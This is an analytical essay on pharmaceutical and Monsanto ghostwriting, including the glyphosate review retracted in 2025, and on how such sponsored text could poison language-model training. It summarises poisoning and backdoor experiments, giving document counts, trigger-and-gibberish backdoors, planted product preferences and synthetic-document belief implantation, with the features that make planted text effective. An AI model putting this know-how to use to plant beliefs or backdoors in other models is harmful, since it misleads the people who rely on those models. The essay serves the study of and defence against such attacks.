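James Beck, a lawyer whose firm has defended drug companies, told Levin that the ghostwriting issue is "mostly bogus". Beck argued that top doctors have hundreds of articles to their names and can't possibly write them all from scratch, and that help with the writing does not change the underlying data. *Ghosts in the Machine* begins with a professor who had about 800 articles and had lately been publishing forty a year, but treats this output as a symptom of the problem.

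Professional medical writers argue that ghostwriting means hidden help, and that help disclosed in the article is legitimate. Besides the Good Publication Practice guidelines, they can cite the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, under which a writer who does not meet every condition for authorship is listed in the acknowledgements. GlaxoSmithKline told Levin that its policy prohibits ghostwriting and that its outside writers are always either listed as authors or acknowledged.

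There is some evidence that medical writers improve articles. Gattrell and colleagues (2016) compared 110 reports of randomised trials that declared a medical writer's help with 123 that did not. They checked the reports against items from CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting trials. At least half of the items were completely covered in 39% of the reports with a writer and 21% of the others. Reviewers also rated the English acceptable more often in reports with a writer. Some of the researchers worked for a medical communication company, and a sponsor that can afford a writer can usually also afford better statisticians and trial managers. But the result is plausible, since following checklists is part of a medical writer's job.

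Woolley and colleagues (2011) reported that only 3 of 213 papers retracted for misconduct had a declared medical writer. This is weaker evidence, because ghostwriters are by definition undeclared.

The defence is sound but incomplete. A writer who insists on reporting the planned primary outcome makes a sponsor's spin easier to detect, and a developer who removed every professionally written article from a training corpus would lose some of the best-reported trials. But disclosure can be so vague that it misleads. Alastair Matheson, who ghostwrote articles from the mid-1990s until 2012, describes a "culture of misattribution" that emphasises the academics' role and downplays the company's. Study 329, for example, included Laden's name but did not disclose that she had written the first draft.

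### A manuscript that reached the wrong reviewer

One ghostwritten manuscript was found before publication, mostly by luck. In 2004 a contractor working for AstraZeneca offered Fugh-Berman, later the main analyst of Wyeth's files, an author credit on a forthcoming article. Weeks later she received a finished draft of nearly 2,500 words and a request for any changes within a week. She declined, and a few months later the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* asked her to review a submission, which she recognised as almost the same text under another author's name.

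The journal rejected the article and published Fugh-Berman's account. The journal called the company "ABC Drugs" on its lawyers' advice, but Fugh-Berman later named AstraZeneca in *The Guardian*. AstraZeneca and the contractor, Rx Communications, denied ghostwriting and said Rx had sent her another academic's manuscript by mistake. That would explain the draft but not the earlier offer to credit her.

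The article described the dangers of combining warfarin, an old anti-clotting drug, with herbal supplements. AstraZeneca was then developing a rival drug that would supposedly be safer for people who took supplements, so the article could help the company without promoting its product. Someone searching a training corpus for suspicious praise of that drug would have missed the article.

### The glyphosate review of 2000

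Jay Siwek, a former editor of *American Family Physician*, wrote in 2016 that once distorted information enters the literature, "other authors unwittingly incorporate it into other articles". The best test of this claim is an article on glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, because researchers have traced the article's later influence so thoroughly. Its most important readers were regulators rather than prescribing doctors.

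In April 2000, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a 49-page review of Roundup's safety by the pathologist Gary Williams and the toxicologists Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. It concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans" under expected conditions of use. Kaurov and Oreskes write in Undark that a Monsanto employee hoped the review would become "'the' reference" on the subject. The advocacy group U.S. Right to Know reports in *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems* that in 2001 another employee asked whether the team who had worked on the review could have Roundup polo shirts as thanks.

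Monsanto then used the review in arguments with other scientists. *Glyphosate Results Revisited* (Farmer, Lash and Acquavella, 2005), a letter to a journal, faulted a study of farmers for citing the review on one point while neglecting its long section on genetic damage. Farmer worked for Monsanto and Acquavella had retired from it. Readers of the letter had no way of knowing how much the company's staff had contributed to the review.

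The Monsanto emails became public in March 2017, while plaintiffs who blamed Roundup for their cancers were suing the company in federal court in San Francisco (Fortune, 2017). In a 2015 email about how to produce a new paper more cheaply, the Monsanto executive William Heydens wrote that the company could do the writing and outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

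The review stayed in the journal unchanged. In 2018, three other glyphosate papers listing Williams as an author received an expression of concern and long corrections because the authors had not fully disclosed Monsanto's role. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports this, and also that Williams's college found "no evidence" in 2017 that he had broken its rule against signing ghostwritten work.

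### Where the review went

Kaurov and Oreskes published their tracing of the glyphosate review in September 2025 as *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper*. They set out to study ghostwriting rather than glyphosate, and Kaurov called the review "just a random paper" in AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*. They searched academic papers, the Overton database of policy documents, and Wikipedia's editing history, and used AI to process more text than they could read.

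The review was in the top 0.1% of cited papers on glyphosate. WDET's *How a fake study shaped 25 years of pesticide policy* (2026) reports that it spread to hundreds of academic papers and dozens of government documents. According to the abstract that Nestle (2025) quotes, most citations in all three kinds of source had no caveat, even after 2017.

Some official documents relied on the review to reassure the public. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service cited it when answering a question about cancer, and called such reviews "the most credible and reliable sources of information". In 2024, seven years after the emails came out, Health New Zealand cited it in guidelines for public health officers on agrichemical drift, as support for saying that glyphosate has low acute toxicity. Kaurov gives this example in the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*.

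A citation doesn't prove that the review changed anyone's decision. Melanie Kah, an environmental scientist in Auckland, welcomed the retraction but thinks the review's effect on current decisions is probably minimal. She points out in the same article that there are hundreds of experimental studies of glyphosate's toxicity. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) said in 2017 that its experts had worked mainly from the original studies and raw data, and that proof of ghostwriting would not change its assessment.

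Three English Wikipedia articles cited the review on 1 December 2024. Several editors had tried to remove it or add a warning about its authorship, but others had generally reversed those changes. *Is Wikipedia a merchant of (non-)doubt for glyphosate?* (e_mln_e and Bayer, 2025) summarises the reasons. (Tilman Bayer co-writes a newsletter on Wikipedia research and shares his name with Monsanto's owner by coincidence.) Editors argued that under Wikipedia's strict rules on medical sources, a peer-reviewed article should stay unless later reviews had criticised its methods or findings. They also argued that lawyers could have picked the emails selectively.

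The newsletter's reviewer thinks Kaurov and Oreskes did not take this reasoning seriously enough. The same rules keep unfounded controversies out of articles on other health topics, and an entry that mentioned the ghostwriting would arguably have to mention EFSA's response too. This is a fair defence of the editors, but their policy meant Wikipedia would not correct the citation until the journal acted. Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training data, so one journal's delay could affect many models.

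Articles can spread like this without a famous company behind them. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to a suspected paper mill, a business that mass-produces papers and sells places on the author list. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited these papers.

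### Retraction, and two more papers

Kaurov and Oreskes wrote to the journal on 25 July 2025, assuming that others had already asked for a retraction. Its co-editor, Martin van den Berg, knew of no earlier request. He investigated within a month, and the retraction appeared in late November. He told Retraction Watch that the paper could have been retracted in 2017, but that two "parallel information streams" had failed to connect. Kaurov guessed that "everyone thought that someone else would do it".

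The notice's two main grounds are that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the review without being named as authors, and that the review's conclusions on cancer relied only on unpublished Monsanto studies although other studies existed. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the acknowledgements had credited Monsanto's scientists for "scientific support".

By June 2026 another publisher, Taylor & Francis, was investigating two more papers in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims*. One is a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland, and the other is a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim. Heydens's email had mentioned Greim, Kier and Kirkland as names that could go on the new paper. Kirkland says that the 2013 article "was not ghostwritten", and one of Greim's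 co-authors stands by the integrity of the 2015 review. Bayer points out that the Greim paper openly listed a Monsanto employee as an author.

SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026) summarises a Mother Jones report on a memo from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The memo shows that the agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote the 2013 paper. The agency kept relying on the paper without telling the public it was ghostwritten.

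### The case against the retraction

In July 2026, 66 researchers called on the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that the notice identifies no scientific flaw or proven fraud. The missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, they write, so the company could not have shared them, and the review disclosed their omission. Later reviews and official assessments with access to those studies reached similar conclusions. Borgert and colleagues argue that doubts about a paper should be answered with a scientific rebuttal, and they call retracting one without showing an error "censorship".

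Their answer on the missing studies seems reasonable, and the retraction certainly doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, but the EPA and EFSA disagree. The editorial is much less convincing on who wrote the review. It relies on the college's inquiry and on EFSA's view that the review had disclosed its links to Monsanto. In a 2017 statement that Bayer quoted to AgFunderNews, EFSA said its experts "were under no illusion about the links", because the review acknowledged Monsanto's help. But the help EFSA described was supplying unpublished studies, not writing the article. Heydens was recalling events from fifteen years earlier, so he could have exaggerated, but it is hard to see why he would invent a precedent for his own colleagues.

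Many of the signatories are professors or retired professors of toxicology. Others work for Dow Chemical, for an American trade association for cleaning products, or for consulting firms such as Exponent. Ten declare recent work or legal involvement connected with glyphosate, and 56 declare nothing. Greim, whose 2015 paper the editorial cites as support, also signed. So did the present editor-in-chief of *Critical Reviews in Toxicology* and the editor who ran it from 1987 to 2025, during which time it published both papers now under investigation. The declarations go back only five years, so they would not have to cover a paper from 2015.

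The editorial also raises the other side's interests, though these do not settle who wrote the review. The Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's work, and the signatories link the fund to litigation campaigns against industry. Kaurov declares the grant and says he has no financial interest in pesticides. Jason MacLean, who joined them in seeking retraction of the two later papers, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate.

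Two weeks later, Borgert and colleagues published a corrigendum that did not change the argument. It removed a reference to a Retraction Watch article that the editorial had credited to "Mozart M", apparently after Mike Mozart, who took the photograph.

Citation totals for the review vary widely. Retraction Watch reports 614 from Web of Science, Borgert and colleagues say over 1,200, and Ian Shaw, a toxicologist quoted by the Science Media Centre, says 1,311. The last two do not name a database, but the totals probably differ because the databases cover different sources. Web of Science counts citations from a selected set of journals, while broader services also include theses, reports and books. Web crawlers collect those too, so the larger totals may be a better guide to how often the review comes up in training data.

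### How long correction takes

The glyphosate review was retracted more than 25 years after it was published. Outsiders had no access to the emails for almost 17 of those years. The emails were then public for another eight years before anyone complained to the journal, which retracted the review four months later. If a sponsor placed a similar review in 2026 and kept its role secret for almost 17 years, nobody outside the company would learn of it until about 2043, and each new model might train on the review in the meantime.

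In the cases below, no editor discovered the problem without outside help. These are only the cases that somebody found. The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis told AFP, in a story carried by TerraDaily, that he was sure there were many more such papers, but that they are "very difficult to unearth unless one goes really deep in litigation cases". Typical delays may therefore be longer than those below, and some articles may never be exposed.

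| Case | Published | What exposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca's warfarin manuscript | Rejected before publication | A reviewer who had been offered the authorship, around 2004 | The journal published her account |
| Parke-Davis's gabapentin articles | Mostly 1990s | A whistleblower's lawsuit, filed in 1996 | Guilty plea in 2004, files searchable online in 2006 |
| Eleven recast antidepressant trials | Before 2008 | Statistical comparison with FDA files, 2008 | The same study gave the FDA's results |
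| Study 329 on paroxetine | 2001 | A company document at an FDA hearing, 2004 | Expression of concern in 2025 |
| Eden's paper for Wyeth | 2003 | A Senate inquiry and lawsuits, 2008–2009 | The journal said in 2010 that it was satisfied |
| Glyphosate review | 2000 | A lawsuit, 2017 | Retraction in 2025 |
| Two later glyphosate papers | 2013 and 2015 | The same lawsuit, 2017 | Still under investigation in June 2026 |

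## Training experiments: how planted text reaches and changes a model

A sponsored article that stays in the literature for 25 years has many chances to enter a training corpus. To affect a model, it has to be crawled and pass the filters, and the model has to learn something from it that later training doesn't undo. Researchers have tested both steps, though apparently never with a drug company's own articles.

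### From a comment box to a corpus

Graf and colleagues estimated the inclusion probability for one cheap method, posting comments on other people's web pages. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 archived pages and found them on 3.4%. In archived copies, they then replaced real comments with planted ones and ran the pages through Dolma 3's extraction software and filters. The software kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed every filter. Multiplying the three stages gives

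0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The paper's introduction has a slightly higher figure, 0.15%.

Of 100,000 crawled pages, about 3,400 would have comments, 2,400 would still contain the planted text after extraction, and 130 would reach the corpus. The wording of the comment seems to matter little. Pages with their original comments passed the filters at a similar rate, 7.2%. The team also had an AI model revise the planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. The filters score whole pages, so a comment's survival depends mostly on the rest of the page.

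The estimate is probably too high. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, to avoid harming them, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators or spam protection. In a larger sample, fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments allowed commenting without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the inclusion probability to about 0.03%.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is still about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because it assumes an attacker who tries every page in the crawl, and because the first figure is a share of crawled pages while the second is a share of the pages left after filtering.

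Buying advertisements would not work as a way to plant text. The team examined more than a million advertising slots on archived pages and found no text advertisements, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts. A large advertising budget would therefore give a company no advantage in planting text.

### How journal articles get in

Journal articles can avoid most of these obstacles when a developer adds PubMed's collections directly, as the makers of The Pile did. The general web still supplied a significant part of that corpus's medical content. In the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues sorted The Pile's components by how easily an outsider could have put misinformation in them. They labeled web pages and code repositories "vulnerable" and PubMed and Wikipedia "stable", because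 editors, reviewers or other users check what goes into those two.

That division makes sense for an anonymous vandal, but Wyeth's hormone therapy articles would have counted as safe under it. Wyeth's contractor, DesignWrite, included peer review in its timetable and wrote the replies to the reviewers itself.

Nobody seems to have measured the inclusion probability for a journal article. If an editor accepted one submission in four and a developer added all of PubMed Central to the corpus, the probability would be 25%, nearly 200 times the estimate for a comment. It would be higher for a contractor that resubmits rejected papers to another journal within ten working days.

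But the advantage depends on the corpus. Graf and colleagues note that two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb, come entirely from Common Crawl. An article gets into those only if the crawler finds it on an open page and the page passes the filters. Some academic publishers also license their journals to AI companies, which can add paywalled articles that a crawler would miss. Articles can also enter through specialised models. Das and colleagues describe some early clinical models, such as BioBERT, that developers trained directly on biomedical articles.

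A paper's claims can enter a training corpus through Wikipedia even if the corpus doesn't include the paper. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia's text in time for the edits to appear in a public copy of the site. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open model, so they calculate that such edits could poison about 0.27% of that data. A sponsor doesn't need to tamper with Wikipedia if the site's editors accept the sponsor's review as a source. Three English Wikipedia articles still cited the glyphosate review in 2024, and editors there defended it.

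### Fake medical articles in The Pile

Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile. They used GPT-3.5 to write 50,000 fake medical articles, averaging 600 tokens, that contradicted accepted guidance but read like real research. They mixed this text into the training data of models with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation made a model more likely to produce harmful medical text.

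The larger models trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so even 0.001% of the data was about a million tokens, or some 1,750 articles of that length.

The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical models, which include thousands of questions from licensing and entrance exams. One likely reason is that the fake articles covered only a few subjects, so a model could get all of them badly wrong and still lose few marks. Models this small probably do poorly on such exams anyway, so their scores have little room to fall. The researchers found the harm by reading hundreds of passages about the poisoned subjects. They also propose an automatic way to screen a model's answers.

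Two features of the experiment limit what it suggests about a commercial poisoner. The researchers prompted the models with the beginnings of sentences, such as a medical term followed by "treatment", and read the continuations. But a person who asks a chatbot a question is using a model that has had a good deal of further training. The fake articles were also much cruder than a sponsor's. They told readers to do things that could hurt them, which most of the Wyeth sentences that Fugh-Berman collected did not do.

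According to a count in the supplement, terms for conditions such as depression and stroke appear most often in The Pile, and the names of particular medicines are among the rarest. An article planted by a drug company about a new drug would therefore make up a larger share of the text on its subject than one about high blood pressure.

### A trigger and 250 documents

The best-known number in this field comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether an attacker must supply a fixed percentage of the training data or a fixed number of documents. If a fixed percentage were required, the largest models would be very hard to poison.

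They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. To create a gibberish backdoor like the one Zhang and colleagues had tested, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. In a second experiment, with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, the number of planted documents again mattered far more than their share of the data.

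Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the dilution. They found that training on more clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic later training. They also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) takes up that question for AI agents and notes that the earlier pretraining studies tested only what chatbots write.

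### Preferences between companies

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues had already planted beliefs as well as backdoors in models. The models had up to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them planted. To plant beliefs, they wrote queries about 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, with answers that always favoured the same side of each pair. After two further rounds of training, the poisoned models still favoured that side more than clean models did, for both products and facts.

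Zhang and colleagues tested poisoning rates below 0.1% only for the gibberish backdoor, so the much lower threshold people often cite from this study, 0.001%, doesn't apply to product preferences.

Graf and colleagues did test lower rates for preferences. They trained a separate set of models for each of three pairs of companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. The planted texts were short questions and answers, such as one claiming that Pfizer's vaccine causes milder side effects than Moderna's. A model that favours neither company would score about 50%. The table gives the rise in score, in percentage points, over a clean model of the same size.

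| Parameters | 0.1% planted, before instruction tuning | 0.1%, after | 0.001% planted, before instruction tuning | 0.001%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +11.2 | +2.3 |

Before instruction tuning, the planted text had a clear effect, shifting the largest model by 11 points even at the lowest rate. Instruction tuning, which contained no planted text, then removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest kept 14%.

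The effect remaining in the largest model may be little more than noise. The test had 20 held-out items for each pair of companies, and after tuning, a hundred times as much planted text made almost no difference (2.6 points against 2.3).

The format mattered too. The texts behind the table had labels marking the user's and the assistant's turns, which make such texts easy to filter out. Graf and colleagues also tested similar text without labels. At 1.3 billion parameters and a rate of 0.1%, the unlabelled version raised the score by 18.2 points before tuning but lowered it by 0.3 points after. Journal articles have no such labels, so this result is more relevant to a sponsor, and the loss of the effect after tuning is discouraging.

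But the planted texts were also very repetitive, with only 40 used to train each model. At 1.3 billion parameters and a rate of 0.1%, the planted text came to about 52 million tokens, so if each text ran to 50 tokens, it appeared roughly 26,000 times in the training data. Publication plans are far more varied. Wyeth's messages appeared in reviews, supplements, posters and patient handouts, with different wording and authors, and a model might learn more from that variety.

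Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetition of instructions in 1.0%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Fluent sentences that make sense need no cleaning up, and a ghostwritten review consists entirely of such sentences. Only 34.3% of the rewritten documents kept the planted text's question-and-answer form. The rest of the surviving claims became plain prose, which may fade more easily in later training. The team did not test this by training a model on the rewritten text.

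### Thousands of documents that agree

Other researchers want to change a model's beliefs for safety reasons, for example to make it forget dangerous knowledge. Their main technique is to have one model write thousands of varied documents that all assume some false fact, and then train another model on them. Of the techniques in these experiments, this one is the most similar to a publication plan.

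In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, an instruction-tuned model with 70 billion parameters. One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they generated 40,000 training documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

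They tested the result more severely than Graf or Zhang did. They set the model tasks that involved the fact only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Most of the implanted beliefs survived these tests, and the model often defended them with details from the planted documents. Letting a smaller reasoning model reason for longer did not reliably help it find the error.

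The belief usually appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues then changed the documents to see what made them effective:

- **Consistency** mattered a great deal. Revising poor documents so that they agreed with the story and stated it more directly made them much more effective. Making them look more realistic helped much less.
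- **Variety** made little difference when the researchers asked about the fact directly. It made a large difference on tasks where the model had to apply the fact without a reminder.
- **Credibility** hardly mattered. Documents worked about as well whether they cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday words did weaken the belief on some tests.
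- **Plausibility** mattered most for whether a belief survived a challenge. False claims about recent events or technical details held firm, while a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law was fragile.

The first two results fit the drug companies' methods well, since the companies' publication plans repeated the same messages in several kinds of document. Sponsors also choose plausible messages, because doctors would reject implausible ones.

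The important difference concerns the role of credibility. Wyeth and its contractor spent months finding professors to sign articles, but these experiments suggest that a model would have learned much the same from unsigned ones. The evidence is somewhat mixed, because Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models can learn to favour sources that look trustworthy. A professor's name may still help an article reach the corpus by persuading an editor to publish it.

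Telling the model after training that it had learned something false lowered its belief only slightly. Retraction notices and expressions of concern may also have little effect, although they would be part of the training data.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies the technique to a drug, using models trained on false accounts of the FDA's approval of Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS. Training on fewer documents or mixing in more unrelated text reduced the traces of the false fact inside the model, but also affected how far the model accepted the fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares the technique with prompting. It tests 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact, against models given false facts in their instructions. The trained beliefs were more resistant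 to argument over several turns. It may therefore be easier to argue a chatbot out of a false claim from a page it looks up during a conversation than out of one it learned in training.

All these models learned the false fact at the end of their training, with no later training to weaken it. A sponsor's articles would go in at the beginning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) intervened between these two points. After pretraining and before the usual tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents about how the model should behave. Models given identical tuning ended up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Text can therefore affect what a model learns from later training, as well as persist despite it. The experiment concerned values rather than medical facts, and the developers controlled the whole process.

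### When other text disagrees

A corpus that contains a sponsor's reviews will usually also contain independent studies. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested what happens when true and false statements conflict. They continued pretraining models of 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 simple subjects, such as the capital of France, and varied the share of statements that were false. The statements' styles ranged from news to social media.

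| Share of statements that were false | Answers that matched the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or more | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The abstract gives 55% for a range that starts at 50%, which makes the attack look stronger than the detailed results do. When true and false statements were equally common, most answers did not match the false version. True statements in the corpus evidently protect a model, but they may not protect it completely. Errors still occurred when true statements outnumbered false ones nine to one, although a model trained without the false statements might have made some of those errors too.

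In the sertraline case, one contractor handled about three-fifths of a year's pages on the drug, a share that would fall between the second and third rows. The comparison is only suggestive, because the sertraline articles were mostly slanted rather than false, and the models in the experiment trained only on the disputed statements. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the number of false statements from the effect of their share, because each extra false statement replaced a true one.

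The kind of error matters as well as the amount. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how much of the model's probability went to the right solution:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all the possible wrong solutions)

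A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the wrong solutions contained random mistakes, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59%, so it had partly filtered out the errors. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, showing no preference for the correct ones. Nearly all of the shortfall from 50% came from the false solutions being slightly shorter.

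The one exception was a false rule that spoiled only the first step of a calculation. The models somewhat favored the correct answer over it, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The experiments also used tiny models and school mathematics, where a wrong answer is plainly wrong. But if the pattern extends to medicine, honest mistakes by many researchers would partly cancel out in training, while articles that repeat a sponsor's key message would not.

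Repetition across the documents in a prompt also affects models. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that repeating a claim can overturn a model's usual preference for one source over another, and that instructions to the model don't fully prevent this. Burr's suggestion at Wyeth to rework the same drafts under new authors' names would produce this kind of repetition.

### Why 250 documents may not be enough for a belief

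People who quote Souly's result sometimes assume that 250 articles could make a model recommend a drug. The main problem is competition. The trigger in a backdoor is a phrase that appears nowhere else in the corpus, so the planted documents are all the model ever reads about it. A drug already has its own literature. If *n* planted articles join *m* existing ones, their share of the subject is

*n* / (*n* + *m*)

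For a trigger, *m* is zero, so the share is 100% however large the rest of the corpus is. That probably explains much of why the number of documents needed stayed constant as the models grew. Another 250 articles would make up about 7% of the total for the best-selling drug, which has 3,200 journal articles, but 93% for a new drug with 20. A fixed number could therefore be far too small for one product and more than enough for another.

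Souly's documents were also long, averaging 1,680 tokens. Graf and colleagues use the figure of 250 and their inclusion probability to estimate that a commenter would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. But their planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them would contain only about 3% as much text as 250 of Souly's documents. The estimate may therefore be much too low, even for a backdoor.

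The gap between backdoors and beliefs looks smaller when measured in tokens. Slocum's implanted beliefs took 1 million to 5 million tokens, 2 to 12 times the 420,000 for Souly's backdoor. In Graf's experiment, the lowest poisoning rate gave the 1.3-billion-parameter model about 520,000 planted tokens, which moved its preference towards one company by 11 points before tuning. A sponsor would need a belief to survive tuning and argument, which seems to take more tokens.

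Tuning also affects the two differently. Ordinary tuning data never contains a backdoor's trigger, so it doesn't directly contradict the backdoor. A chatbot's tuning data may well include balanced answers to questions about medicines, which could counteract a product preference. Yet Zhang's backdoor for harmful requests did not measurably survive tuning, while the product preferences did. Whether an effect lasts evidently depends on more than the presence of a trigger.

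### Larger models and subtler text

Most of these experiments used small models, because training a large one from scratch costs too much. Graf's largest had 1.3 billion parameters, Alber's 4 billion, Zhang's 7 billion and Souly's 13 billion. Zhang and colleagues also used only about 5% of the text in a full training run on their corpus.

Studies disagree on how these effects change with model size. In Graf's results, larger models kept less of the planted preference after tuning. In Slocum's, larger models adopted implanted beliefs more readily. Souly found no change with size, and Zhang found no clear pattern for beliefs. The techniques differ too much to say which trend would apply to a commercial model trained on trillions of tokens. Graf's tuning was also brief compared with that of leading developers. Their longer tuning might remove planted preferences more thoroughly, or it might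 not cover an obscure drug at all.

Slocum's 70-billion-parameter model is the closest in size to the models people use, but half the documents in its last stage of training were about one false fact. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 5 million planted tokens would be 0.00005%. None of these experiments tested whether varied, consistent documents at that concentration would produce a belief that lasts through tuning.

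The planted text was also much blunter than what drug companies published. The experiments used false statements, one-sided comparisons and gibberish, while the Wyeth articles used hedged sentences that were often accurate, and the antidepressant makers left out whole trials. To test the effect of leaving out trials, a researcher could train two models on the same medical corpus, except with the reports of a drug's failed trials removed for one model, and ask both how well the drug works. If the drug and its trials were invented, the researcher would know the correct answer in advance, and existing literature wouldn't affect the models' answers.

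## Tests of finished models and reports from the market

Researchers can't repeat those training experiments on commercial chatbots, whose makers seldom disclose their training data. Researchers usually test the finished models instead, by supplying text in the prompt or checking what the models retained from training. Some companies are already trying to change chatbots' answers, mostly by posting text where AI search tools will find it.

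### Spin in trial abstracts

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested whether spin influences language models as it influences doctors. They gave 22 models the abstracts from an earlier study of human experts. The abstracts reported 30 cancer trials in which the treatment had failed on every primary outcome, but made the results sound better than they were. The earlier researchers had also written a neutral version of each abstract, within 25 words of the original's length. They had replaced drug names with labels such as "treatment A" so that readers couldn't rely on what they already knew.

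One pair of abstracts describes a trial in advanced breast cancer. Both give the same main result, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The original concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the other drug and offers an additional option for patients. The neutral version concludes that treatment A "was not more effective".

One of the models' three tasks was to judge whether an abstract contained spin. They were right 67% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 97%. Models specialised for medicine averaged 63%, about the same as general-purpose open models.

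Another task was to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The human experts had rated treatments 0.71 points higher after reading the version with spin, and the models rated them 3.38 points higher. Every model, including those that were good at detecting spin, shifted more than the experts. The experts also thought the trials with spun abstracts were less rigorous, so some of them may have noticed the overselling and allowed for it.

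The neutral versions sometimes contained extra facts as well as plainer wording. The breast cancer version added the death rates and another measure on which treatment A did no better, so a careful reader could have good reason to rate the treatment lower. But the experts read the same abstracts, so the extra facts do not explain why the models' ratings shifted so much more than theirs.

For the remaining task, the models rewrote each abstract in plain language for a ten-year-old. Three of the models then rated the treatments based on these summaries, and their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. No patients read the summaries, so it is unclear how much the spin would have affected them.

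Yun and colleagues then tried to reduce the effect by changing the prompt.

| How the models rated the treatment | Average rise in rating due to spin |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 3.38 |
| Told their own earlier verdict on whether the abstract had spin | 2.59 |
| Told the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| Asked to check for spin and then rate, in a single prompt | 1.14 |
| Human experts, plain question | 0.71 |

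The single prompt removed about two-thirds of the effect. The results were less encouraging on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o wrote the neutral versions. The initial effect was smaller, at 1.99 points. Giving the models the correct verdict roughly halved it, but giving them their own verdict made no difference.

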